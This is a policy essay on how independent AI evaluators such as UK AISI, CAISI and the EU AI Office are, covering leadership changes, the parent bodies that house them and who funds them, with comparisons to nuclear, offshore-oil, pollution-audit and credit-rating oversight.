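CAISI has had the most turbulent leadership. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was gone within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department thanked Burns but said it had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. Anonymous sources told The Washington Post that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, because officials were concerned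 that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a bitter dispute (summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, also citing the Post, adds that the White House acted after realising where he had worked.

In both versions, the appointment was reversed almost immediately, and the department's version does not rule out pressure from the White House. The reversal suggests that the White House can veto the department's choice, and any later director would know that. It was not punishment for a test result, because Burns had no time to produce a finding.

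Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July 2026 after about three months, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Even Argentina's central bank governors lasted longer on average. It is hard to tell from outside whether a head resigned freely or under pressure, because the resignation letter can be the same in both cases.

Arvind Raman then became acting director. He already ran the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that contains CAISI, and had been sworn in there only three weeks earlier. Before that, he was dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). The Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to announce a new director within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

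By then, the director's title may have mattered less than who the centre's staff reported to. In October 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, were to move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to manage the centre jointly. If the report is right, the invitation came at about the time of Burns's appointment, and a protected term for the director would have done little to protect staff who reported to someone else.

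UK AISI's changes of director have been more orderly. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, left in 2025 when he was promoted to interim director general for AI in the department that then contained the institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, when Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

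The prospect of promotion can influence a head as much as the threat of dismissal. An official who hopes to rise in the department has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if nobody asks them to. Ilott's career shows how close the career paths at AISI and in the department are, though not that this incentive affected AISI's work. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that he moved again in August 2026, to lead the government's new AI Taskforce. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* describes the taskforce's job as driving AI strategy and unlocking AI's opportunities for growth.

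Jade Leung's posts overlap more directly. She was AISI's chief technology officer while advising the prime minister on AI. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would give up both jobs because of personal circumstances and become the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. Such links help AISI's findings reach the prime minister quickly, but they also mean that some of its leaders share responsibility for a strategy that those findings could undermine.

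De Zoete had been a special adviser to a Conservative minister and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign before he took a part-time civil service post in March 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He helped to set up AISI under a Conservative government and now runs it under a Labour one, so he is hard to describe as one party's appointee.

British civil service rules limit ministers' involvement in appointments. When Sovereign AI, another government AI unit, named a managing partner in 2026, it explained that ministers had taken no part in the recruitment because it was a civil service post. *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) describes a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates. A competition like this restricts a minister's choice of candidate, but it does not stop the government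 from moving the official to another job later.

The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is part of the European Commission's civil service. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, was already a Commission director when she took the post in 2024. Under its staff rules, the Commission cannot easily dismiss a senior official, but it can reassign one or retire one in the interests of the service, so the head is more likely to lose the post than the salary.

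The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The experts must be independent of AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone. The Commission selects up to 60 of them for renewable terms of 24 months. Two years is short by the standards of Gilardi's index, and the Commission can drop an awkward expert without giving a reason for removal. But most panel members presumably have careers elsewhere and would lose little if dropped. In the model above, cutting the loss from 10 units to 2 would raise the number of heads who report at a 60% risk from four to nine.

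### The case for removable heads

Defenders of removability argue that officials who hold public power should answer to someone voters can replace. The Supreme Court quotes James Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the lowest officers up to the president and from the president to the community. Protecting officials from removal may also fail to produce neutral experts. The majority warned that an agency free of the president often becomes more subservient to Congress, and an AI evaluator might instead come to favour the developers that give it access.

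There is also a practical argument for making the head removable. A head may be incompetent, miss dangers, or raise so many false alarms that nobody listens, and one whom no one can remove would stay in the job for years. Outsiders can rarely check an evaluator's work, so the people who supervise it may be the only ones who notice the problem.

Protecting heads from dismissal can keep poor ones in office, but heads who can be dismissed at will may report less of what they find. These effects can be compared using DeAngelo's formula, which multiplies the chance of finding a problem by the chance of reporting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute finds a dangerous ability with probability 0.6 under a competent head and 0.2 under a poor one, and that one head in five is poor. Protected heads report 70% of what they find, and heads whom ministers can dismiss at will report 40%.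 If ministers spot and replace every poor head, the public learns of the danger with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If heads are protected, the poor ones stay and the average chance of discovery falls to 0.52, but the public learns of the danger with probability 0.52 × 0.7 = 0.36.

In this example, protecting the head from dismissal gives the better result, even though the example assumes that ministers judge competence perfectly. Allowing dismissal at will would do better if heads who serve at will reported more than about 61% of their findings. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much the threat of dismissal discourages reporting, which counts of dismissals do not measure. The example also leaves out false alarms, which strengthen the case for allowing removal.

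Several protections discourage abuse of the removal power without taking it away. Congress can still set a term of years for an office. The Supreme Court recalls in a footnote that Madison proposed a fixed term for one Treasury official "unless sooner removed by the President". The BLS commissioner's term has the same form. McEntarfer's dismissal shows that such a term does not prevent early removal, and that its one real benefit is to make an early departure conspicuous and invite questions about the reason.

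Limits on choosing a replacement may protect an evaluator's independence more than limits on removal. If the Senate must confirm a new head, a president can remove the old one but cannot freely choose the next, provided that the law also says who serves in between. CAISI meets neither condition. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes for commissions, which would stop a president's appointees from acting alone. At a testing body, however, a quorum rule could let a president block publication by leaving seats empty, because the body might be unable to publish anything without a quorum. Requiring career staff to publish completed results on a set date, whoever is in charge, would avoid this problem.

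Britain has no constitutional obstacle to stronger protection, and it already has a model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes forecasts that can embarrass the Treasury. Under a 2011 law, the chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the office's chair. Parliament could apply the same rule to the director of AISI, although a government with a majority could also repeal it.

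## Evaluators housed in ministries, standards agencies and regulators

UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office are all divisions of larger public bodies, so protecting their directors from dismissal would not by itself make them independent. The parent body would still set the unit's remit and budget, decide whom it may hire and what it may pay them, and clear its publications and press statements. It also chooses the unit's name, and a new name can signal to staff that some of their work is no longer welcome.

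In DeAngelo's terms, an evaluator's remit, funding and hiring mostly affect its chance of finding a problem, and press clearance affects its chance of reporting one. A parent body can reduce either chance without changing any test results. For example, if a department leaves a virologist's post empty for a year, the biological tests get worse, but outsiders see only slow recruitment.

### A directorate, a centre and an office

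The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which makes it a division of a ministry. Parliament has passed no law establishing it, so ministers can change its remit in a press release, and a prime minister can move it to another department without a vote. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and says its "unique structure within the government" lets it work like a start-up. It is unusual mainly in how it recruits and pays people, but it reports to a minister through senior officials in the ordinary way.

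CAISI is one level further down, within NIST, a Commerce Department laboratory agency that has served American industry since 1901. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, which makes it easier for them to work with but means it can't require them to do anything. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress, NIST's last appropriation was $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which CAISI received $10 million. That is about 0.5% of NIST's budget and, according to ABC News, about an eighth of UK AISI's funding.

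The administration has proposed raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The stated aims of the increase include the global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A centre funded for those purposes has a reason to show that it helps American companies sell, and a damaging report on an American model would make selling harder.

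The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision of January 2024, inside its directorate-general for digital policy. It is the only one of the three bodies that also enforces a law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a company that supplies general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine these companies took effect in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. The Office does this work using powers that belong to the Commission, whose members are politicians.

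Because the Office has legal powers, it does not have to rely on developers' goodwill for access. Those powers also make an adverse finding more consequential, since it could start a legal case against a large American company in the middle of a trade dispute. The Office also has promotional work, and has contained units for innovation and robotics alongside its units for safety and compliance. In February 2025 the Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe, and nine months later it proposed delaying some of the Act's obligations to help European business. The Office's enforcement record is too short to show whether any of this will make it lenient.

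### New names and new remits

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasised weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud, added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's formal remit, since its founding paper had listed effects on society among its four areas, but some of the older work continued. The institute later published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, and it still lists alignment (making AI systems behave as their designers intend) among its research areas.

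America went further in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that officials had imposed "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. The centre kept the job of testing for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, but it also gained duties that have little to do with testing, including guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

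Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The focus of the centre's public reports has changed, however. In late 2024, under its old name, it published the results of joint pre-release tests with UK AISI of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Its most prominent evaluations as CAISI covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of Republican Senator Budd, praises the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones.

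Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal, reports that White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports while the government put a new executive order into effect. Internal testing was to continue. In a letter to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios at the White House, Senator Ted Budd asked for the centre's research to be published "to the extent possible". He sent a copy to the commerce secretary, who is nominally in charge of the centre.

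The pause does not seem to have been total. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the pause was reported. A parent body that let its evaluator criticise foreign products but held back its reports on domestic ones would produce this record, though a single exception is weak evidence of such a pattern.

CAISI received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*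 also closely match those Lutnick set out in 2025. The renaming changed the center's work far less than the June instruction about publishing did.

### What Executive Order 14409 assigns to whom

The order that led to the pause was signed on 2 June 2026 and created a second system for testing frontier models. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not name CAISI. It gives the main roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, while CISA defends civilian ones.

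| Task | Lead | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House officials; Commerce, through NIST |
| Decide which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | National cyber director, president's science adviser, CISA, War Department |
| Design a voluntary scheme for government access, up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House officials; Commerce, through NIST |
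| Set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA |

NIST therefore has a say in how the tests work but no guaranteed say in which models they cover. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. An evaluator without a statutory basis has no means of objecting when its work is given to another body. CAISI could lose the most important part of its job while keeping its name, staff and budget.

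The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provided no new money and left the agencies' roles in technical work such as benchmarking unclear. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity is a core competence of the Treasury. CIO Dive also reported that industry shaped the order. In May, Trump refused to sign an earlier version that allowed up to 90 days for review, after technology executives and some of his advisers said that was too long.

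The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch an error. The agency is also a likely customer. Three days after the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA might therefore prefer to keep quiet about a dangerous ability that it would like to use.

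### Courting developers while testing their models

DSIT has wanted the same few companies to provide their models for testing and also to invest and help modernise public services. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025 covered adoption of its products, possible investment in British data centres, and the sharing of technical information with AISI. A partnership with Google DeepMind followed in December, and AISI signed a separate research memorandum with the company.

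Suppose AISI finds a serious flaw in a model's safeguards a week before its minister is due to announce a data centre with that model's developer. Without anyone ordering the finding suppressed, the press office can ask for a month's delay to keep the two announcements apart. By then, the developer may have released a newer model that makes the result look out of date. The people arranging the investment and the people reporting the flaw answer to the same minister, so AISI has no outside party to appeal to.

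The memoranda are not legally binding, and AISI has no power to compel access. A developer that took offence at a report could withdraw from both the testing and the investment, which makes a frank report riskier for the department than if it wanted only one of them. But a company that hopes for government contracts has a reason to keep supplying AISI with models, so the arrangement may give the institute access it would otherwise lack. The evidence so far concerns the motive and opportunity to change a finding to please an investor, and nobody has shown that a British minister or official has done so.

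Some of AISI's supporters would like it to do more promotional work. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that it support Britain's AI testing industry by helping firms become trusted providers and shaping what the government requires when it buys their services. They concede that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit. The role would also give AISI a stake in the success of companies whose work it might have to criticise. They would not have AISI lead the use of AI in the public sector, though their concern there is overstretching its technical staff.

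The conflict is sharper at the Commerce Department, which has more ways to help or hurt a developer. It authorised exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to a company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, and presented the approvals as promoting "continued American AI dominance". In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. A developer that volunteers a model to CAISI is giving it to the department that can restrict its sales, which might encourage developers to cooperate or to share as little as possible.

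The department has also loosened its rules against interfering with science. Its August 2026 policy dropped earlier commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) to Lutnick. The letter concerns economic and population statistics and does not mention CAISI, but the policy applies to the department's agencies generally, including NIST. According to the letter, Lutnick also called the independence of federal statistical agencies "nonsense". The change leaves CAISI staff with one less rule to cite if someone interferes with their work.

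### Nuclear power and offshore oil

Governments have combined promotion and oversight before, and in three cases they later separated the two functions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the AEC updated an estimate published in 1957 of the damage a worst-case reactor accident could do, and their figures were much worse. The AEC withheld the update until 1973. By then it also faced criticism over emergency cooling, because small-scale tests in Idaho had suggested that the water might not reach an overheating core. At public hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories voiced doubts that the commission had played down.

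In 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave its regulatory staff a separate reporting line, so different staff handled regulation and promotion. Both branches still answered to the same commissioners, who wanted reactors built. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an energy research agency.

Japan placed its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged NISA to be effectively independent of the ministry's energy promoters, but suggested making this clearer in law. After a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, a commission of inquiry appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, called the regulators' independence from politicians, the promoting ministries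 and the operators "a mockery" in its 2012 report.

The Diet commission found that NISA knew about safety problems and did not act on them. By 2006, NISA and the plant's operator, TEPCO, both knew that a tsunami higher than the plant was designed for could cut off all its power. NISA neither made TEPCO fix this nor told the public. It had also learned of measures the United States adopted after the attacks of September 2001 for keeping a reactor cool after losing power, but did not pass them on to the operators. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident. Better tests would not have fixed NISA's main failure, which was not reporting or acting on what it already knew.

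The US Minerals Management Service had a financial interest, as well as a policy one, in the industry it inspected. It leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected royalties that were among the federal government's largest sources of non-tax revenue, and inspected the rigs for safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The president's commission on the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come to overshadow safety. Within a month of the explosion, the interior secretary ordered the service split into three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

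### Whether separation improved oversight

These cases show that serious failures can occur when one agency does both jobs. They can't show how often, because nobody holds an inquiry into a combined agency that hasn't had a disaster. A decade without a major accident after the jobs are split is also weak evidence that the split worked. Suppose the chance of a major accident is 2% a year whatever the regulator's structure. The chance of ten years without one is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so roughly four in five reorganisations that had no effect would look like successes a decade later.

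The new bodies' record is better evidence, and it is mixed. Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. President Carter's commission on the accident found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and habits. American plants became safer afterwards, but by then the NRC had reformed its rules in response to the accident and the industry had set up its own inspectorate, so little of the improvement can be attributed to the 1974 split.

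The offshore separation was only partial, because the leasing and safety bureaus both still answered to the interior secretary. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated incidents, checked environmental compliance and enforced its rules. New drilling regulations issued after the spill make it even harder to tell what the split itself achieved.

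Japan offers the best case for separation. A new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 as a commission attached to the environment ministry, with a rule meant to stop its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. Its decisions have since been very expensive for operators. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at Sendai because it missed the authority's deadline for anti-terrorism facilities, and in 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it. It is hard to imagine the authority's predecessor, NISA, doing either. But the authority also had stronger legal powers than NISA and the support of a frightened public, and any regulator might have been tougher after Fukushima, wherever it was housed.

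Separation seems to help when it brings new powers and some change of staff, and to do little when the same staff continue under a new name. The comparison with AI evaluators is also imperfect, because the AEC and NISA could order changes to a reactor, whereas UK AISI and CAISI cannot order anything. Moving them out of their departments would remove one reason to keep quiet but would not oblige anyone to act on their findings.

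### The case for staying inside government

Some tests require secret information, as the UK government argued when it founded its institute. Staff with security clearance can learn from the intelligence agencies what real attackers find difficult, and a charity's staff usually can't. This is a strong argument for some tie to government but a weaker one for housing evaluators where they are now, because CAISI's remit covers only unclassified evaluations and Executive Order 14409 assigned the classified ones elsewhere.

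Staff with security clearances can work outside a ministry. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models for the agencies that make the decisions. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared specialists. They work under long-term government contracts and accept restrictions on outside work, so they don't rely on developers' fees. They would still depend on the defence department that sponsors them, and the extra step would take up part of a 30-day review.

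Pay is another argument for the present British arrangement. AISI needs people whom developers would readily hire, and ordinary civil service salaries would not attract many of them. In 2025 it advertised its most senior research posts at about £145,000, more than half of it an allowance for technical skill on top of standard pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count recruitment among AISI's successes, despite salaries below the private sector's. However, this exemption from normal pay rules is at central government's discretion, and a minister could let it lapse. A statute can give a body the legal right to set its own pay, as it does for Britain's financial regulator.

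Closeness to ministers may be the advantage that evaluators outside government find hardest to reproduce. If a test shows on a Friday that a model due for release on Monday can break into hospital networks, the evaluators have to reach a minister over the weekend, and the minister has to trust them. A White House official made a similar argument for moving CAISI's leaders, telling The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring them closer to where decisions are made, according to Reuters. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News mentions another argument, that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money by moving closer to the president. The report also describes critics' fear that officials could mute findings to suit the technology industry.

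A minister who hears bad news early can act on it, but can also keep it from everyone else. An evaluator that reports to ministers therefore serves the public best when it also has a reporting channel they do not control, such as a legal duty to report to parliament. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A statute would at least require a future secretary or president to seek Congress's approval before abolishing the centre.

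## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Evaluators outside government do not answer to a minister, but they need income, and the companies whose models they test have both the money to fund them and a stake in the results. DeAngelo's work on auditors explains why depending on a client's money matters even without bribes. An auditor usually expects to earn fees from the same client for years, and it could lose them if it reports a breach, because the client may hire someone else. Keeping quiet protects those fees but exposes the auditor to fines, lawsuits and lost business if the breach is discovered later.

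An auditor that cared only about money would stay silent whenever

chance of losing the client × value of its future fees > chance of exposure × penalty for silence

Suppose an AI evaluator expects $6 million of future work from a developer and sees a 40% chance of losing it if it reports that a model has a dangerous ability. Reporting then has an expected cost of $2.4 million. If staying silent carries a 5% chance of later exposure, which would cost the evaluator $20 million, silence has an expected cost of only $1 million, so the evaluator has a financial reason not to report. Reporting would have the lower expected cost if the chance of losing the work fell below about 17%, or if the chance of exposure rose above 12%.

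| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the evaluator and few people check its work | 40% × $6m = $2.4m | 5% × $20m = $1m | Silence |
| An outside body assigns evaluators at random, which cuts the chance of losing work to 5% | 5% × $6m = $0.3m | 5% × $20m = $1m | Reporting |
| A second team repeats some tests, which raises the chance of exposure to 20% | 40% × $6m = $2.4m | 20% × $20m = $4m | Reporting |

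With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of exposure has to exceed 12% before reporting becomes the cheaper choice.

DeAngelo used this reasoning to argue that large audit firms are more trustworthy, because a firm that hides one client's breach puts its fees from all the others at risk. If a firm has 40 other clients worth $6 million each and would lose them all if exposed, a 5% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $12 million, compared with the $2.4 million it risks by reporting. For an evaluator with three other clients, the same chance means an expected loss of only $0.9 million. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so no AI evaluator can have enough clients among them to get this protection.

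The model leaves out honesty and concern about the danger itself, which probably motivate many AI evaluators more than fees do. It shows the direction of the financial incentive, but only evidence can show how much that incentive changes people's behaviour.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories that had to submit a pollution audit to the state regulator every year, and that hired and paid the auditors themselves. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, auditors and factories both said that a plant could buy a report for as little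 as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
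- **Checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

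These figures also give a rough estimate of DeAngelo's probability that an auditor both finds and reports a breach. Under the old system, 44% of readings were over the limit in repeat measurements but only 16% were in audits, so auditors reported about a third of the violations. Under the new system, the shares were 39% and 33%, so they reported about six in seven. The estimate compares overall rates instead of matching individual readings, so false alarms could hide some missed violations.

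Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot fully explain the improvement. The result is also evidence against the idea that auditors become so used to seeing things from the client's side that changing their incentives makes no difference.

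Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, but almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up even when auditors reported them honestly.

### Which part of the reform worked

The fall in false reports can be attributed only to the package as a whole. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor if there were no checks, and an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency if auditors were not randomly assigned.

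The evidence for two of the parts, accuracy rewards and rechecks, is weaker because it does not come from randomised comparisons. Reported pollution at plants in the new system declined through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy rewards began. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after one of their plants was rechecked. The experiment thus gives no support to a reform that only moves evaluators' pay into a central pool.

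A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Mayors chose the professional auditors who oversaw their towns' budgets until a 2011 law introduced random assignment. Each town switched when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched. Debt repayments rose by 9% and budget surpluses by 8%, mainly because towns collected more property tax.

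Before the reform, 57% of auditors got a second term and 31% lived in the town they audited. Both figures then fell to about 1%. The effect was larger in towns where the last auditor chosen by the mayor was in a first term and could still get another, as the fee model would predict. But Vannutelli measured towns' finances, not the accuracy of audit reports. The auditors also advised on budgets, so some of the improvement may reflect better advice.

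### Bond ratings and factory inspections

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's stopped charging investors for its corporate bond ratings in 1970 and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same change in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. It finds that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to match Moody's once issuers paid both.

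Jiang and colleagues calculated that the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, worth $51,000 a year in interest savings to an issuer in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain by pleasing the issuer or where the issuer had more need of a better rating, so a general loosening of standards is an unlikely explanation.

A higher rating can still be as accurate as a lower one, however. A company that pays for a rating may also share more private information with the agency, and agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after they changed their fees. AI evaluators are in a similar position because the developer that pays them also controls their access. A paid evaluator's more favourable report could reflect leniency, better information or both. Researchers can compare bond ratings with later defaults, but most of the dangers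 that AI evaluators test for have no comparable record of outcomes.

Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often use auditors to inspect working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large firm. Audits recorded about 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did, an average of 5.9 compared with 6.5. The analysis controlled for each factory's permanent characteristics, but who paid was not random. Buyers may have chosen to pay for audits when they suspected trouble, which would produce the same pattern.

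Teams also recorded 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, so about four courses would offset the difference associated with who paid. An AI evaluator that refuses developers' money but can't afford experienced staff might therefore miss as many problems as a better-funded, developer-paid evaluator leaves out.

The effect was much larger in Gujarat than in the factory audits, perhaps because auditors in Gujarat were often paid too little to do the work and hardly anyone checked it. The factory auditors worked for a global firm with a reputation to protect. AI evaluators also have reputations, and many publish their methods, but outsiders can seldom repeat a test on an unreleased model. Applying any of these percentages to AI evaluators would be unwise.

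### Where AI evaluators get their money

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, risks and test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

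The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss other financial ties. Counting evaluations also gives a quick set of automated questions the same weight as a month of expert testing. Still, the map shows how few outside organisations there are to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of the small group of specialised private evaluators.

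OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credits for using its models, and that some decline. It adds that payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator could still lose future work after an unfavourable one. In the fee model, that loss can be $2.4 million even if the evaluator receives a fixed fee for every job.

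METR's stated policy is to take no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models and computing credits. OpenAI's account cites Apollo Research's report on the o1 model but does not list who accepted payment, so it is harder to tell whether Apollo was paid. Readers of a system card need to know whether each evaluation was paid for, because an organisation may do unpaid tests for one developer and paid work for another.

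Credits from a developer create less dependence than cash if the evaluator can use them only to test that developer's model. Without them, the evaluator would have to buy the same access from the developer, so the credits mainly save it an expense. Credits that the evaluator can also use for its other research are closer to a grant, and losing them could halt projects unrelated to the developer.

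Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks to examine how the company tests its models for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

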